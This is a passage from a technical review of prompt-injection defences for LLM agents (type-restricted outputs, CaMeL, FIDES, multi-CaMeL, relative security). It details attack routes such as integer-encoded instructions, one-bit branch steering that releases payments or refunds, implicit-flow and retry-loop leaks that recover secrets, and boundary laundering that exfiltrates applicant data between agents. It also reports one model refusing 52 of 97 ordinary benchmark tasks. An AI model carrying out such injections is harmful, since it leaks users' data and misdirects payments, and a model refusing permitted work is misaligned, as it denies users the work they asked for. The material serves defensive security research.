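Willison's controller lets the planner model see a category chosen from a fixed list. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) extends this to four types of value: integers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list. The quarantined model can return several such values at once, in a list or a record. Any free text stays in variables that the planner model can pass on but not read.

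The team built three agents for tasks in which the planner model has to learn something from untrusted text:

- **Shopping:** The quarantined model reads each customer review and returns two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. The planner model receives the median of each score, the number of reviews and the rest of the product page.
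- **Scheduling:** The quarantined model turns an email thread into a list of suggested times, each from a fixed set of slots. The planner model compares them with the user's calendar and either proposes other times or books the meeting.
- **Bug fixing:** The quarantined model reads a bug report and explores the code. It returns one of 52 bug categories, one of three sizes of repair and a list of code regions. Each region has a file number, a first and last line, and one of eight roles, such as "suspected to contain the bug".

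The bug-fixing agent needs two more models. The first writes three repair plans from the returned fields, without seeing the bug report. The second reads the report and returns only the number of the plan it judges best. The planner model then makes the repair in a clean copy of the code.

| Agent | Test | Model | Utility, undefended | Utility, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
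|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 500 requests, five attempts each | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | 100 pairs of people | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 180 real bugs | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zero success rates follow almost directly from the design. The attacks used a fake safety warning about a product, a request for the user's whole calendar and an instruction to create an unrelated file. Each could succeed only if its text reached a model able to act on it, which the output types prevented.

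None of the attacks was designed to produce misleading scores, times or line numbers. Jacob and colleagues exclude this kind of deception from their threat model and list it as a limitation. The results are therefore good evidence that the defence works against injected instructions, but weak evidence about whether it prevents false answers.

The scheduling test also counts an attack as successful only if a marker phrase from the private event descriptions appears in the agent's emails. A recipient who proposes one slot after another could learn from the replies which hours are free, and the test would not record this leak. Some of that disclosure is unavoidable when two people arrange a meeting.

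Restricting the types did not measurably reduce performance in shopping and scheduling, but the bug-fixing agent solved 81 bugs instead of 123. A bug report often explains what the software should do, which a category and a few line numbers cannot convey. Twin Agent's free-text hints avoided such a loss on a different set of bugs, but they can carry instructions.

Jacob and colleagues also needed considerable testing on a separate set of bugs to settle on these fields. Each new kind of task is likely to need similar design work.

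### Can an integer carry an instruction?

Jacob and colleagues allow integers because, they argue, an instruction needs free text. Taken literally, this is wrong, since an integer can encode any text. The standard computer codes for "H" and "I" are 72 and 73, so 7273 can stand for "HI". At two digits per capital letter, a 100-digit integer can hold 50 letters.

The paper allows any integer in ℤ, with no general limit on size. It calls for a small limit on the length of lists to prevent "decoding attacks", presumably attacks in which several short values together spell out a message. But the quarantined model determines the list's length in both the scheduling and the bug-fixing agent, and the paper gives no maximum for either.

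Encoding an instruction is only half of such an attack. The planner model would also have to decode the number and obey the result, and Jacob and colleagues did not test whether a model would do this. Dongol gives a condition that covers both halves. Let σ(*v*) be the form in which an untrusted value *v* reaches the model, and let parse(*x*) be the instruction that the model finds in *x*, or ⊥ if it finds none. Injected instructions have no effect if

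parse(σ(*v*)) = ⊥ for every *v*.

Whether the condition holds depends on the model as well as the filter, since no filter would protect a model that treated every number as a command. Restricting the output type therefore still relies on an assumption about the model, but a much weaker one than assuming it will ignore instructions in plain text.

A small range makes the assumption easier to defend. A developer can consider all 11 possible review scores, or every option on a fixed list, but not every 100-digit number. Ordinary software can enforce suitable ranges by rejecting a score above 10, a file number that matches no file, or a line number beyond the end of the file.

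### How much can an answer carry?

A field with *k* possible values carries at most log₂ *k* bits of information. For several fields, the limits add up:

total bits ≤ log₂ *k*₁ + log₂ *k*₂ + … + log₂ *k*ₙ.

| Field | Possible values | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| Review score from 0 to 10 | 11 | 3.5 bits |
| Bug category | 52 | 5.7 bits |
| One of nine meeting slots on any of seven days | 63 | 6.0 bits |
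| Non-negative integer of up to 100 digits | 10¹⁰⁰ | 332 bits |
| Text of exactly 100 characters, with 95 possible characters | 95¹⁰⁰ | 657 bits |

A list can carry information in its order, repeats and length as well as in its items. Ten meeting slots chosen from the 63 possible ones, in any order and with repeats allowed, carry about 60 bits, and a longer list carries more. If software sorts the list and removes duplicates, each slot is either present or absent, so the list carries at most 63 bits however many slots the quarantined model returns.

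Suppose an agent goes through 40 emails from suppliers. The quarantined model answers one yes-or-no question about each email, then chooses which of eight departments should handle the batch. The answers carry at most

40 × log₂ 2 + log₂ 8 = 40 + 3 = 43 bits.

The answers can combine in 2⁴³ (about 8.8 trillion) ways, but 43 bits can hold only six characters of ordinary text at seven bits each. Even an attacker who controlled every email could not fit a useful sentence into the answers.

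Now suppose the question about each email is whether a manager has approved the payment it mentions:

```python
for email in supplier_emails:
    approved = ask_quarantined("Has a manager approved this?", email, bool)
    if approved:
        pay_invoice(email)
```

One false "yes" releases a payment. The attacker needs to control only one email and one bit, and the other 42 bits are irrelevant.

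The bit count limits how many outcomes the attacker can choose between but not how harmful the worst one is. If *h*(*v*) is the harm that follows from answer *v*, an attacker who controls the answer can cause

max *h*(*v*), taken over all permitted values *v*.

Cutting a list from eight options to two removes two bits of information, but it improves security against this attack only if it also removes the most harmful option.

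The bit count is a more useful limit for secrets. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, or 13.3 bits. If an outsider can see only one yes-or-no answer from the agent each day, an injection needs 14 days to reveal any PIN with certainty. A free-text reply could reveal it at once.

### Branch steering

The false payment approval is an example of branch steering, because the attacker only chooses between planned branches. If a program makes *b* independent yes-or-no tests, it has at most 2^*b* paths. The planner model wrote all of these paths, but it wrote each one for a case where the answers are true.

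In this made-up example, a shop's agent handles a request for a refund on order 1001:

```python
email = read_email("Refund for order 1001")
returned = ask_quarantined("Has the customer returned it?", email, bool)
urgent = ask_quarantined("Is this an emergency?", email, bool)
if not returned:
    ask_for_return(1001)
elif urgent:
    refund_now(1001)
else:
    send_to_reviewer(1001)
```

Two tests allow up to four paths, and this program has three, all sensible responses to an honest email. A customer who can make both answers "yes" gets an immediate refund without returning anything, and nobody reviews the case. An injection could produce those answers, but an ordinary lie might too, because the quarantined model bases both answers only on what the customer wrote.

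A policy that checks only the tool and the order number would allow this refund, because the shop gives refunds every day and the order number came from the trusted request. The refund is harmful only because the item was never returned. If the system looked up the return in the warehouse's own records, the customer could no longer control whether it treats the item as returned.

Loops quickly make it impossible to inspect every path. The program for the 40 supplier emails has up to 2⁴⁰ paths, or about 1.1 trillion. A reviewer can still read the body of the loop and consider what each branch would do after a wrong answer.

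In the agents built by Jacob and colleagues, the planner model reads the returned values and then decides what to do, rather than following a fixed set of paths. In the bug-fixing agent, it can run any shell command. A malicious bug report could lead the quarantined model to identify a working login check as the source of the bug, with "incorrect conditional logic" as the category. Every field would be valid, but the planner model might weaken the check while trying to repair it. An attack test that looks for an unrelated new file would miss this.

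### FIDES's exception for small answers

As an option, FIDES records an answer's type in its label, so that a policy can treat a small answer more leniently than free text. It orders the types by how much information they can carry:

yes or no ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text.

Costa and colleagues call exceptions for small answers "escape hatches". Even one untrusted bit strictly violates a rule that every tool call must come from trusted inputs, but they accept the exception because a yes-or-no answer is unlikely to carry a prompt injection.

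That argument does not cover a false payment approval, which also needs just one bit. Whether the exception is reasonable depends on the tool, because a false "yes" is a nuisance if it creates an unwanted calendar event but may be expensive if it pays an invoice. FIDES's AgentDojo results exclude the exception, so they do not measure how many more tasks it would allow or what attacks it would admit.

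The type in the label also does not count answers. FIDES joins the labels of values that influence the same result, and joining any label with itself leaves it unchanged:

bool ⊔ bool = bool.

A conversation with 40 untrusted yes-or-no answers can therefore have the same label as a conversation with one. The system would need a separate counter to limit the total.

#### Intended releases and leaks

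Garby and colleagues object that an auditor cannot tell an intended release from a leak by examining a run. Suppose an outsider asks whether Alice is free on Friday, and the log shows the answer "no". The quarantined model may have checked her calendar. But if it also had a confidential document, it may have followed an injected instruction to answer "no" if the document mentions a merger. Both answers have the same type and can pass under the same exception.

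In LLMbda, an auditor can find each endorsement in the program and decide whether it is justified. FIDES's exception is also visible, in the policy, but it can apply to every value of a given type. Neither approach lets the auditor tell from a "no" alone whether a prompt injection influenced the answer.

Dongol's comparison with an agent that never obeys injected text gives "leak" a precise meaning, but showing that an agent does not leak requires a proof for a particular plan and attacker model. The comparison also does not measure how much an injection reveals. Suppose an agent is meant to tell outsiders whether their guess at a secret code is correct, and an injection makes it send the whole code. The basic criterion accepts this because, even without the injection, an outsider could distinguish any two codes by guessing one of them.

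If the code has four digits, an outsider who guesses honestly usually rules out only one of 10,000 possibilities, while the injection reveals the whole code (13.3 bits). Dongol also defines a stricter version, which requires the guess used in the comparison to be fixed without knowledge of the secret, and the agent fails it.

### Free text that a model reads later

A record with fields for a title and a description counts as structured output, but each field may hold any text. If the text goes only to a person, the attacker can mislead that person. If a tool stores or sends it, the attacker controls part of the content. The danger is greatest when a model with tools reads the text later, because that model can act on the injection.

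In the scheduling agent, for example, the quarantined model returns a list of times and a free-text description of the meeting, such as the place and topic. The planner model cannot read the description, but it adds it to the new calendar event. Because the planner model also has access to the user's calendar, the old description could enter its context when the user asks for another meeting next week.

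Jacob and colleagues evaluated each email thread separately, so their tests would not have exposed an attack that takes effect only on a later request. Storing the label with the event fixes this, as it does for an agent's saved notes, because the description then stays hidden from the planner model. A shorter description would leave less room for an injection, but it would still be free text.

### Limiting the harm of a false answer

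Labels are the most general protection, because a policy can refuse a payment whose approval came from an outsider's email. The values in the payment call may all be trusted, so the policy needs something like CaMeL's strict mode, which also labels actions inside a branch. The policy would also block honest approvals from outsiders.

Comparing an answer with trusted data can catch some false answers. An accounting agent could use the invoice number to find the company's own purchase order, then take the amount and account from that order. A false invoice number could still select the wrong order, but it could not introduce a new payee. The bug-fixing agent uses a simple check of this kind, in which software numbers the repository's files before the run and converts the quarantined model's file number back into a path, so the model cannot substitute its own text for a file name.

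Redundant readings help if the attacker does not control most of them. The shopping agent has the quarantined model score each review separately and takes the median. Suppose five reviews score 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9. If an injection in the last review changes its score from 9 to 0, the mean falls from 8 to 6.2, but the median stays at 8.

The attack in the shopping test altered only one review of each product. Someone who writes more than half of a product's reviews can set the median, and the median gives no protection when there is only one review. This is partly why the planner model receives the number of reviews. The missed attacks in the computer-use study showed that having several models read the same material is less reliable, because one piece of manipulated content can fool them all.

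CapLite requires recipients and amounts to be values that the user has stated, because these leave an attacker the least to change. Suppose the user gives the agent a plumber's account number and asks it to pay him 200 when he confirms that the job is done. A false confirmation could release the payment too early, but it could not raise the amount or send the money to anyone else.

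## What gets past the interpreter's tracking?

The interpreter's labels follow a value into every result computed from it. Information can also pass without such a computation, through which branch a program skips, whether the program fails, or how one agent words a request to another. CaMeL's labels miss some of these routes.

### Assignments that never run

CaMeL's strict mode, which also labels actions inside a branch, blocks the program that emails the word "rich" when the user's bank balance exceeds a threshold. Garby and colleagues show that the same information gets out if the branch changes a variable instead of sending the email. They trace the trick to Fenton and Denning, who studied information flow long before language models existed. This reconstruction follows their description:

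```python
tmp = True
rich = True
if account.balance > threshold:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email(outsider, "rich!")
```

The table follows the program in both cases:

| Line | Balance above the threshold | Balance at or below it |
|---|---|---|
| `tmp = True` | `tmp` is true and public | `tmp` is true and public |
| `rich = True` | `rich` is true and public | `rich` is true and public |
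| `if account.balance > threshold` | Runs: `tmp` becomes false and secret | Skipped: `tmp` stays true and public |
| `if tmp` | Skipped: `rich` stays true and public | Runs: `rich` becomes false and public |
| `if rich` | Runs: the email goes out | Skipped: no email |

CaMeL raises a variable's label only when an assignment to that variable runs. When the balance is high, the interpreter correctly labels `tmp` as secret, but the condition `if tmp` is false, so the assignment below it never runs and `rich` keeps its public label. When the balance is low, `rich` is also public. The label is therefore public in both cases, even though the value of `rich` reveals whether the balance exceeds the threshold.

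The program needs both variables. If it started with `rich` as false and set it to true inside the first branch, the interpreter would label `rich` as secret in the run that tries to send the email, and the policy would block the email.

An injection cannot add these lines to a CaMeL program, so the leak can occur only if the program already contains code like this. Programs often set a default and change it under some condition, but the example does not show how often planner models combine these steps in a way that leaks.

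Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that the gap affects trust as well as secrecy. A variable can keep a trusted label even though an outsider's text determined its value, so a policy could accept a payment flag as the user's own decision.

One remedy is to check both branches before running either and raise the label of every variable that either branch could change. This would label more values as secret or untrusted, so the policies would refuse more legitimate calls. Another remedy is to stop the program when a branch that depends on a secret tries to change a public variable. In the example, the program would stop at `tmp = False`, before sending the email. LLMbda applies this rule to its conversation with the model. An observer may still notice that the program stopped, which reveals one bit.

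### A retry loop outside the interpreter

A single one-bit leak is small, but Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL allows the leak to happen repeatedly, because the interpreter runs inside an ordinary Python loop that tries again after a failure. The loop has no labels, so if a policy blocks a program because of a secret, the loop treats the failure as public.

Suppose the user's balance is 700, and an outsider knows only that it is a whole number from 0 to 1,023. A program tries to send an email if the balance is above some threshold. The policy blocks the email, so the program fails when the balance is above the threshold and finishes normally when it is not. Software that chooses each new threshold according to the previous result can close in on the balance:

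| Attempt | Threshold | Result | Balance must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 511 | Blocked | 512 to 1,023 |
| 2 | 767 | Finished | 512 to 767 |
| 3 | 639 | Blocked | 640 to 767 |
| 4 | 703 | Finished | 640 to 703 |

Each attempt halves the range, so ten attempts can identify any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 balances, even though the policy works correctly every time and no email goes out. Limiting retries caps the leak for one request, but an attacker may be able to prompt many requests.

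LLMbda's theorem also allows a secret to affect whether a program finishes. But a failed policy check ends an LLMbda program, so its code cannot catch the failure and try again. The theorem covers a single run, and a script that restarted the agent after every failure would bring the leak back.

An agent could retry only after coding errors and stop after a policy refusal. This would close the route in the table, but coding errors can also depend on data, for example when a program fails to convert a restaurant's rating into a number. Randori avoids this problem by correcting its program before reading any real data.

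### Judging a leak by what the plan already reveals

Closing every route through which data can leak would require enforcing noninterference, which would forbid a calendar assistant from telling outsiders when the user is free. Dongol proposes a standard, relative security, that allows this disclosure but still rules out additional leaks caused by an injection.

The idea comes from research on processors. A modern processor guesses which instructions it will need and runs them early, and the Spectre and Meltdown attacks exploit this behaviour to read secrets. Researchers call a program "relatively secure" if running instructions early leaks nothing more than running them in order would.

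Dongol compares an agent with a reference agent, which runs the same plan under the same policy checks but whose model never obeys untrusted text. Let *A*(*s*, *m*) be what an attacker observes when the user's private data is *s* and the attacker sends the message *m*. Let *R*(*s*, *m*) be the same for the reference agent. In simplified form, the agent is relatively secure if the following holds for any two possible values *s* and *s*′ of the private data:

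if *A*(*s*, *m*) ≠ *A*(*s*′, *m*) for some *m*, then *R*(*s*, *m*′) ≠ *R*(*s*′, *m*′) for some *m*′.

The two messages *m* and *m*′ may differ, so the calendar assistant passes even when an injection prompts its reply.

Dongol proved or disproved relative security for 25 small agents and checked the proofs with the program Isabelle. The agents are test cases for the definition of relative security, and most of the positive results cover only the attacks in each test case.

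#### Messages, timing and refusals

An agent can be secure against an attacker who sees only its emails and leak to one who can also time them. Dongol defines three levels of observation:

- **Messages:** The attacker sees the contents and order of the calls that reach them, such as emails to their address.
- **Timing:** The attacker also sees when each step happens.
- **Refusals:** The attacker also sees which requests the policy refuses, for example through an error message, or which pages the agent reads from the attacker's own server.

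The next table gives an example of a leak at each level:

| What the injection does | What reveals the secret |
|---|---|
| Chooses which of two fixed messages the plan sends | The message |
| Sends a copy of an approved reply early if it matches private data | The timing |
| Requests an internal tool that a private setting may permit | A visible refusal |
| Reads one of two pages on the attacker's server, depending on a secret | The page request |

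An attacker who sees only messages learns nothing in the last three cases. A developer can therefore make a secure agent insecure, without changing its policies, by logging refusals publicly or returning detailed errors to outsiders.

The levels do not form a simple scale, because each compares only certain pairs of runs. The message level compares runs in which the same number of messages arrives between reads. Suppose an injection tells the agent to fetch a permitted newsletter if a secret number is 0 and a forbidden address otherwise. The fetch succeeds only if the number is 0, and a real recipient could notice when the request is missing. The message level reports no leak because it never compares these runs, but the timing level does report one.

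The timing level compares only runs with the same number of steps, so it can miss a leak when the secret changes how long the run takes. An agent can therefore pass at either level and fail at the other, so anyone claiming relative security has to specify the level.

#### The tagged branch

Dongol's tagged-branch example shows how a secret can get past labels that follow only data. The agent gives the quarantined model the user's private notes and an outsider's email, then chooses between two fixed replies. A program for it might look like this, with a made-up question:

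```python
answer = ask_quarantined("Is this a request?", [notes, email], bool)
if answer:
    send_email(outsider, "1")
else:
    send_email(outsider, "0")
```

An uncorrupted model would base its answer on the email alone, but an injection in the email can make the model answer "yes" only if the notes mention a particular client. The interpreter labels `answer` as private because the notes went into the query. But "1" and "0" are constants in the program, so they are public, and the reply passes the policy check whichever one it contains. The attacker learns from the reply whether the notes mention the client.

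The reference agent would give the same reply whatever the notes contained, so this agent is not relatively secure. It also violates noninterference. Explicit secrecy, the standard that FIDES meets, accepts it because it considers only the data in each message. The table compares the three standards on this example and two others:

| Example | Noninterference | Explicit secrecy | Relative security |
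|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar assistant reveals the user's availability | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| An injection adds a password-reset code to its reply | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| An injection chooses between two fixed replies | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |

An implicit flow can carry more than one bit. If labels follow only data flow, a program can copy a whole document by comparing each character with every letter of the alphabet and appending the matching letter from its own code. The resulting text contains only constants from the program, so the interpreter labels it public.

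CaMeL's strict mode should block both the fixed replies and the copied document, although Dongol's model covers only the normal mode. Strict mode still misses assignments in skipped branches, as the bank-balance program shows, so its protection depends partly on how the planner model writes the program.

#### Withdrawing tools before reading

A coarser defence removes tools instead of tracking individual values. Dongol proves that an agent is relatively secure at the message level if its first untrusted read permanently removes every tool an injection could call. The proof covers every plan, but assumes that each injection adds a single tool call and that the model follows injections on a schedule fixed in advance.

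An injection in an untrusted email can use the agent's email tool to send out private data unless the agent gives up the tool before reading the email. If the agent gives up the tool only after reading the email and looking up a secret, the injection can send the secret before the tool is gone. If it gives up the tool between those two steps, the injection can still send private data already in the agent's memory.

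This defence seriously limits what an agent can do, since it can no longer answer an email after reading it. Relative security does not measure this loss, because the reference agent loses the tool too. An agent that refuses every call is relatively secure, so developers have to measure completed tasks separately.

The rule can also fail in a long-running agent. If the agent gets its email tool back for each new task but keeps an old email in its context, the model can follow an instruction in that email and send the new task's data. Clearing the context before returning the tool prevents this, unless the agent reloads the instruction from its saved notes.

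#### What relative security leaves out

Relative security concerns leaks of private data. An injection that deletes the user's mailbox without revealing anything can pass, and so can one that makes the agent pay the wrong person, as long as the payment tells the attacker nothing private. Dongol also leaves out:

- agents whose model chooses every call as it goes, because they have no fixed plan to compare with;
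- models that decide when to obey by looking at a secret or a policy refusal;
- tools whose answers depend on the query, such as a search engine run by the attacker;
- mistakes by the planner model, and systems of several agents.

An agent can also lose relative security when a developer adds a restriction. Suppose the plan emails a report to an outsider, and an injection sends the same report through a web request. The agent still has relative security, because the plan already reveals the report. If the developer removes the email tool, the reference agent no longer reveals the report, and the web request counts as a leak.

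Combining secure parts can cause a leak too. One of Dongol's agents is secure if it can only read email or only fetch web pages, but it leaks if it can do both. The same problem arises on a larger scale when one agent calls another.

### Agents that call other agents

A company might have one agent, called an orchestrator, that coordinates the work and calls other agents as tools. These other agents specialise in databases, email or calendars. Each specialist treats the orchestrator as its user, so it trusts whatever the request contains.

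Text that one agent treats as untrusted becomes trusted once it is part of a request to another agent, a weakness Peters-Gill and colleagues call boundary laundering.

#### The job-applicant experiment

The team connected three CaMeL agents. An orchestrator received the user's request, an SQL agent could query a database, and a notification agent could send emails and Slack messages. All three used GPT-5.2 as both the planner and the quarantined model. The user asked the system to send a Slack message to Julie summarizing all job applicants. The team planted an instruction in the database to send the applicants' data to an outside email address.

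The orchestrator's program had three steps, shown here with simplified wording:

```python
applicants = sql_agent("Get all job applicant information.")
summary = ask_quarantined("Summarise this.", applicants, str)
notification_agent("Send this to Julie on Slack: " + summary)
```

The SQL agent's program ran the query and returned the result. Neither the SQL agent's planner model nor the orchestrator's saw the data, so the injection did not change either program.

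The third line of the orchestrator's program then joined the untrusted summary to a trusted instruction, and the notification agent's planner model read both as one request. Without the injection, the planner wrote a program that sent one Slack message to Julie. The injection made it add an email that sent the applicants' data to the outside address.

The program joins trusted and untrusted text into a single string, repeating the mistake that gave prompt injection its name. All three agents followed their own programs, but the attacker still added an action to the system as a whole.

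A policy on the notification agent's email tool might not have helped. The attacker's address arrived in what looked like the user's request, so the agent would treat it as trusted, and a rule requiring a trusted recipient would allow the email. A policy on the orchestrator could have stopped the attack by refusing to send another agent any request that contains untrusted text.

Protecting each agent separately stops some attacks. In another test, untrusted public data contained an instruction for an SQL agent to open a private database. The agent's planner model never received the instruction, so the attack failed in all five attempts.

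#### When the guarantee carries over

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that control-flow integrity, the guarantee that untrusted data cannot add actions to a plan, almost never extends from the individual agents to the whole system. They consider systems in which every agent except the orchestrator has exactly one parent that calls it. Their proof assumes that:

1. for any tool an agent has, some request makes the agent call it and return the result;
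2. for any two tools an agent has, some request makes the agent call one and use its result in a call to the other. Another agent counts as a tool here, and the two tools may be the same.

Suppose any tool in the system returns untrusted data. The agent with that tool has either a child agent or a parent:

- **It has a child.** By assumption 2, some request makes it call the tool and include the result in an instruction to the child. The child's planner model then reads untrusted text.
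- **It has a parent.** By assumption 1, the parent can ask it for the tool's result. By assumption 2, the parent can include that result in another request to the same agent, whose planner model then reads it.

Either way, untrusted data can influence a planner model, so even a system with only two agents lacks control-flow integrity. The guarantee carries over if no tool returns untrusted data, but then the system doesn't need CaMeL.

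The result shows that at least one request is vulnerable, not that every request is or that every injection would succeed. It depends on agents being able to put any result into an instruction. If an orchestrator could choose only from fixed instructions, assumption 2 would fail, and untrusted data could at most affect which instruction it chose.

#### Separate channels for instructions and data

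Multi-CaMeL, the team's extension of CaMeL, removes the freedom that the proof relies on. Each request to another agent has a message, which the receiving planner model can read, and a set of variables, which it cannot. The last line of the orchestrator's program becomes:

```python
notification_agent(
    "Send the summary to Julie on Slack.",
    variables={"summary": summary},
)
```

The notification agent's program can fetch `summary` and pass it to the Slack tool, but its planner model never reads the text. This is Willison's idea of passing values by reference, extended to requests between agents.

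The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, because the orchestrator's planner model might write untrusted text into a message even if instructed to use the variables. It also keeps the labels on variables when they move to another agent, so policies can apply across the whole system.

Multi-CaMeL tracks labels the same way CaMeL does, so it also misses some implicit flows, as Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge. A message could keep its trusted label even though untrusted text determined part of it. Multi-CaMeL does not rerun failed programs, so the retry leak does not affect it.

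The design also assumes a clear parent and child for each request. Agents that share memory or message each other directly would need labels on every such connection. An agent with several parents would also have to avoid carrying untrusted text from one request into the next.

#### Attacks on MultiAgentDojo

The team tested multi-CaMeL on MultiAgentDojo, an adaptation of AgentDojo that divides each suite's tools among two to four specialist agents and adds an orchestrator. In Workspace, for example, separate agents handle email, the calendar and files. Splitting the tools hardly changed the difficulty. Across five models, unprotected agents completed an average of 67.7% of tasks on AgentDojo and 67.6% on MultiAgentDojo. These averages are calculated from the paper's results for each model, which do not match its stated averages of 71.0% and 71.7%.

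Each model faced 949 attacked runs in each arrangement:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The difference between 0.2% and 0.0% comes from only nine successful attacks in 4,745 runs, five against GPT-4.1 and four against Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of these models, the 95% confidence interval with multi-CaMeL overlaps the one without it. No attack succeeded against the other three models in either arrangement, so they provide no evidence about the difference.

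All nine attacks were cases of boundary laundering, which multi-CaMeL's interpreter is designed to block. The test therefore supports the claim that multi-CaMeL closes this route. It does not show how often an attacker could use it, because the injections come from AgentDojo and were not written to exploit a request between agents. The job-applicant attack succeeded because the user's request required database text to pass from one agent to another.

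Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran every test without policies, because they thought that showing a failure of control-flow integrity was enough to make their point and that any choice of policies would have been arbitrary. The 0.0% therefore does not cover attacks that change a value in a planned action, such as the one on Bob's address. Policies would probably also reduce the number of completed tasks, as they did for single CaMeL agents.

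#### The cost in completed tasks

On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, an orchestrator delegates work to four specialists and a language model judges the result. The team removed 29 of the 141 tasks because the data they needed did not exist. The same five models completed fewer of the remaining 112 tasks with protection:

| Loss in percentage points | Average of five models | Average of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 |
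|---|---|---|
| CaMeL on each agent | 21.6 | 13.4 |
| Further loss with multi-CaMeL | 3.2 | 0.85 |
| Total | 24.8 | 14.25 |

Most of the drop in performance comes from CaMeL itself, not from the separate channels. In both arrangements, tasks failed mainly because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing the data. A smaller problem arose when a specialist could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar machine or period. Because the orchestrator's planner had already written its program and could not read the answer, the program sometimes used the wrong data even without an attacker.

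The pattern was similar on MultiAgentDojo. The two strongest models lost less than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the losses did not shrink steadily with capability. The result for Fable 5 is hard to interpret. The team reports that the model refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, perhaps because it recognised the benchmark as a security test, yet it completed 69.1% of them in the unprotected run.

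A completed task may also be less useful than the score suggests. In one Slack task, the user asks for feedback on the websites of two colleagues, Dora and Eve. With CaMeL on each agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro's orchestrator copied the text of a website into its request to the Slack agent, which followed an injected instruction and sent a malicious link to another colleague. With multi-CaMeL, the Slack agent did not follow a different injection on the same websites, and the team describes the task as completed. But the orchestrator's planner had written the feedback into its program before any model had opened either site, including praise for Dora's "clean design" and Eve's engaging posts.

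### Attackers who know the design

None of these experiments used an attacker who studied the interpreter and adapted to it. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that fixed benchmarks could create the same false confidence in these defences as they did in filters and training. They also compare how several systems handle implicit flows, and conclude that most of them control actions well but handle data theft and side channels poorly.

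Their own experiment tested only Progent, which checks each call against a list of permissions and has no interpreter. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on AgentDojo and averaged three runs:

| Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence, standard attack | 25.8% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% |
| Progent, attack written with knowledge of the defence | 2.6% |

The tailored attack did worse than the standard one, which may mean only that it was weak. The team used a single handwritten template and did not try the kind of automated search that defeated many filters. Narisetty and colleagues leave CaMeL to future work, so their study has no adaptive result for an interpreter-based system.

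A tailored attack on CaMeL would need to differ from one on Progent. CaMeL's planner model never reads the attacker's text, so trying to persuade it would be of little use. The attacker would instead look for ordinary requests whose programs already contain a weakness they could exploit, such as a reply that depends on private notes or a request to another agent that includes text from a web page. AgentDojo's fixed set of 97 user tasks was not chosen to include such programs.
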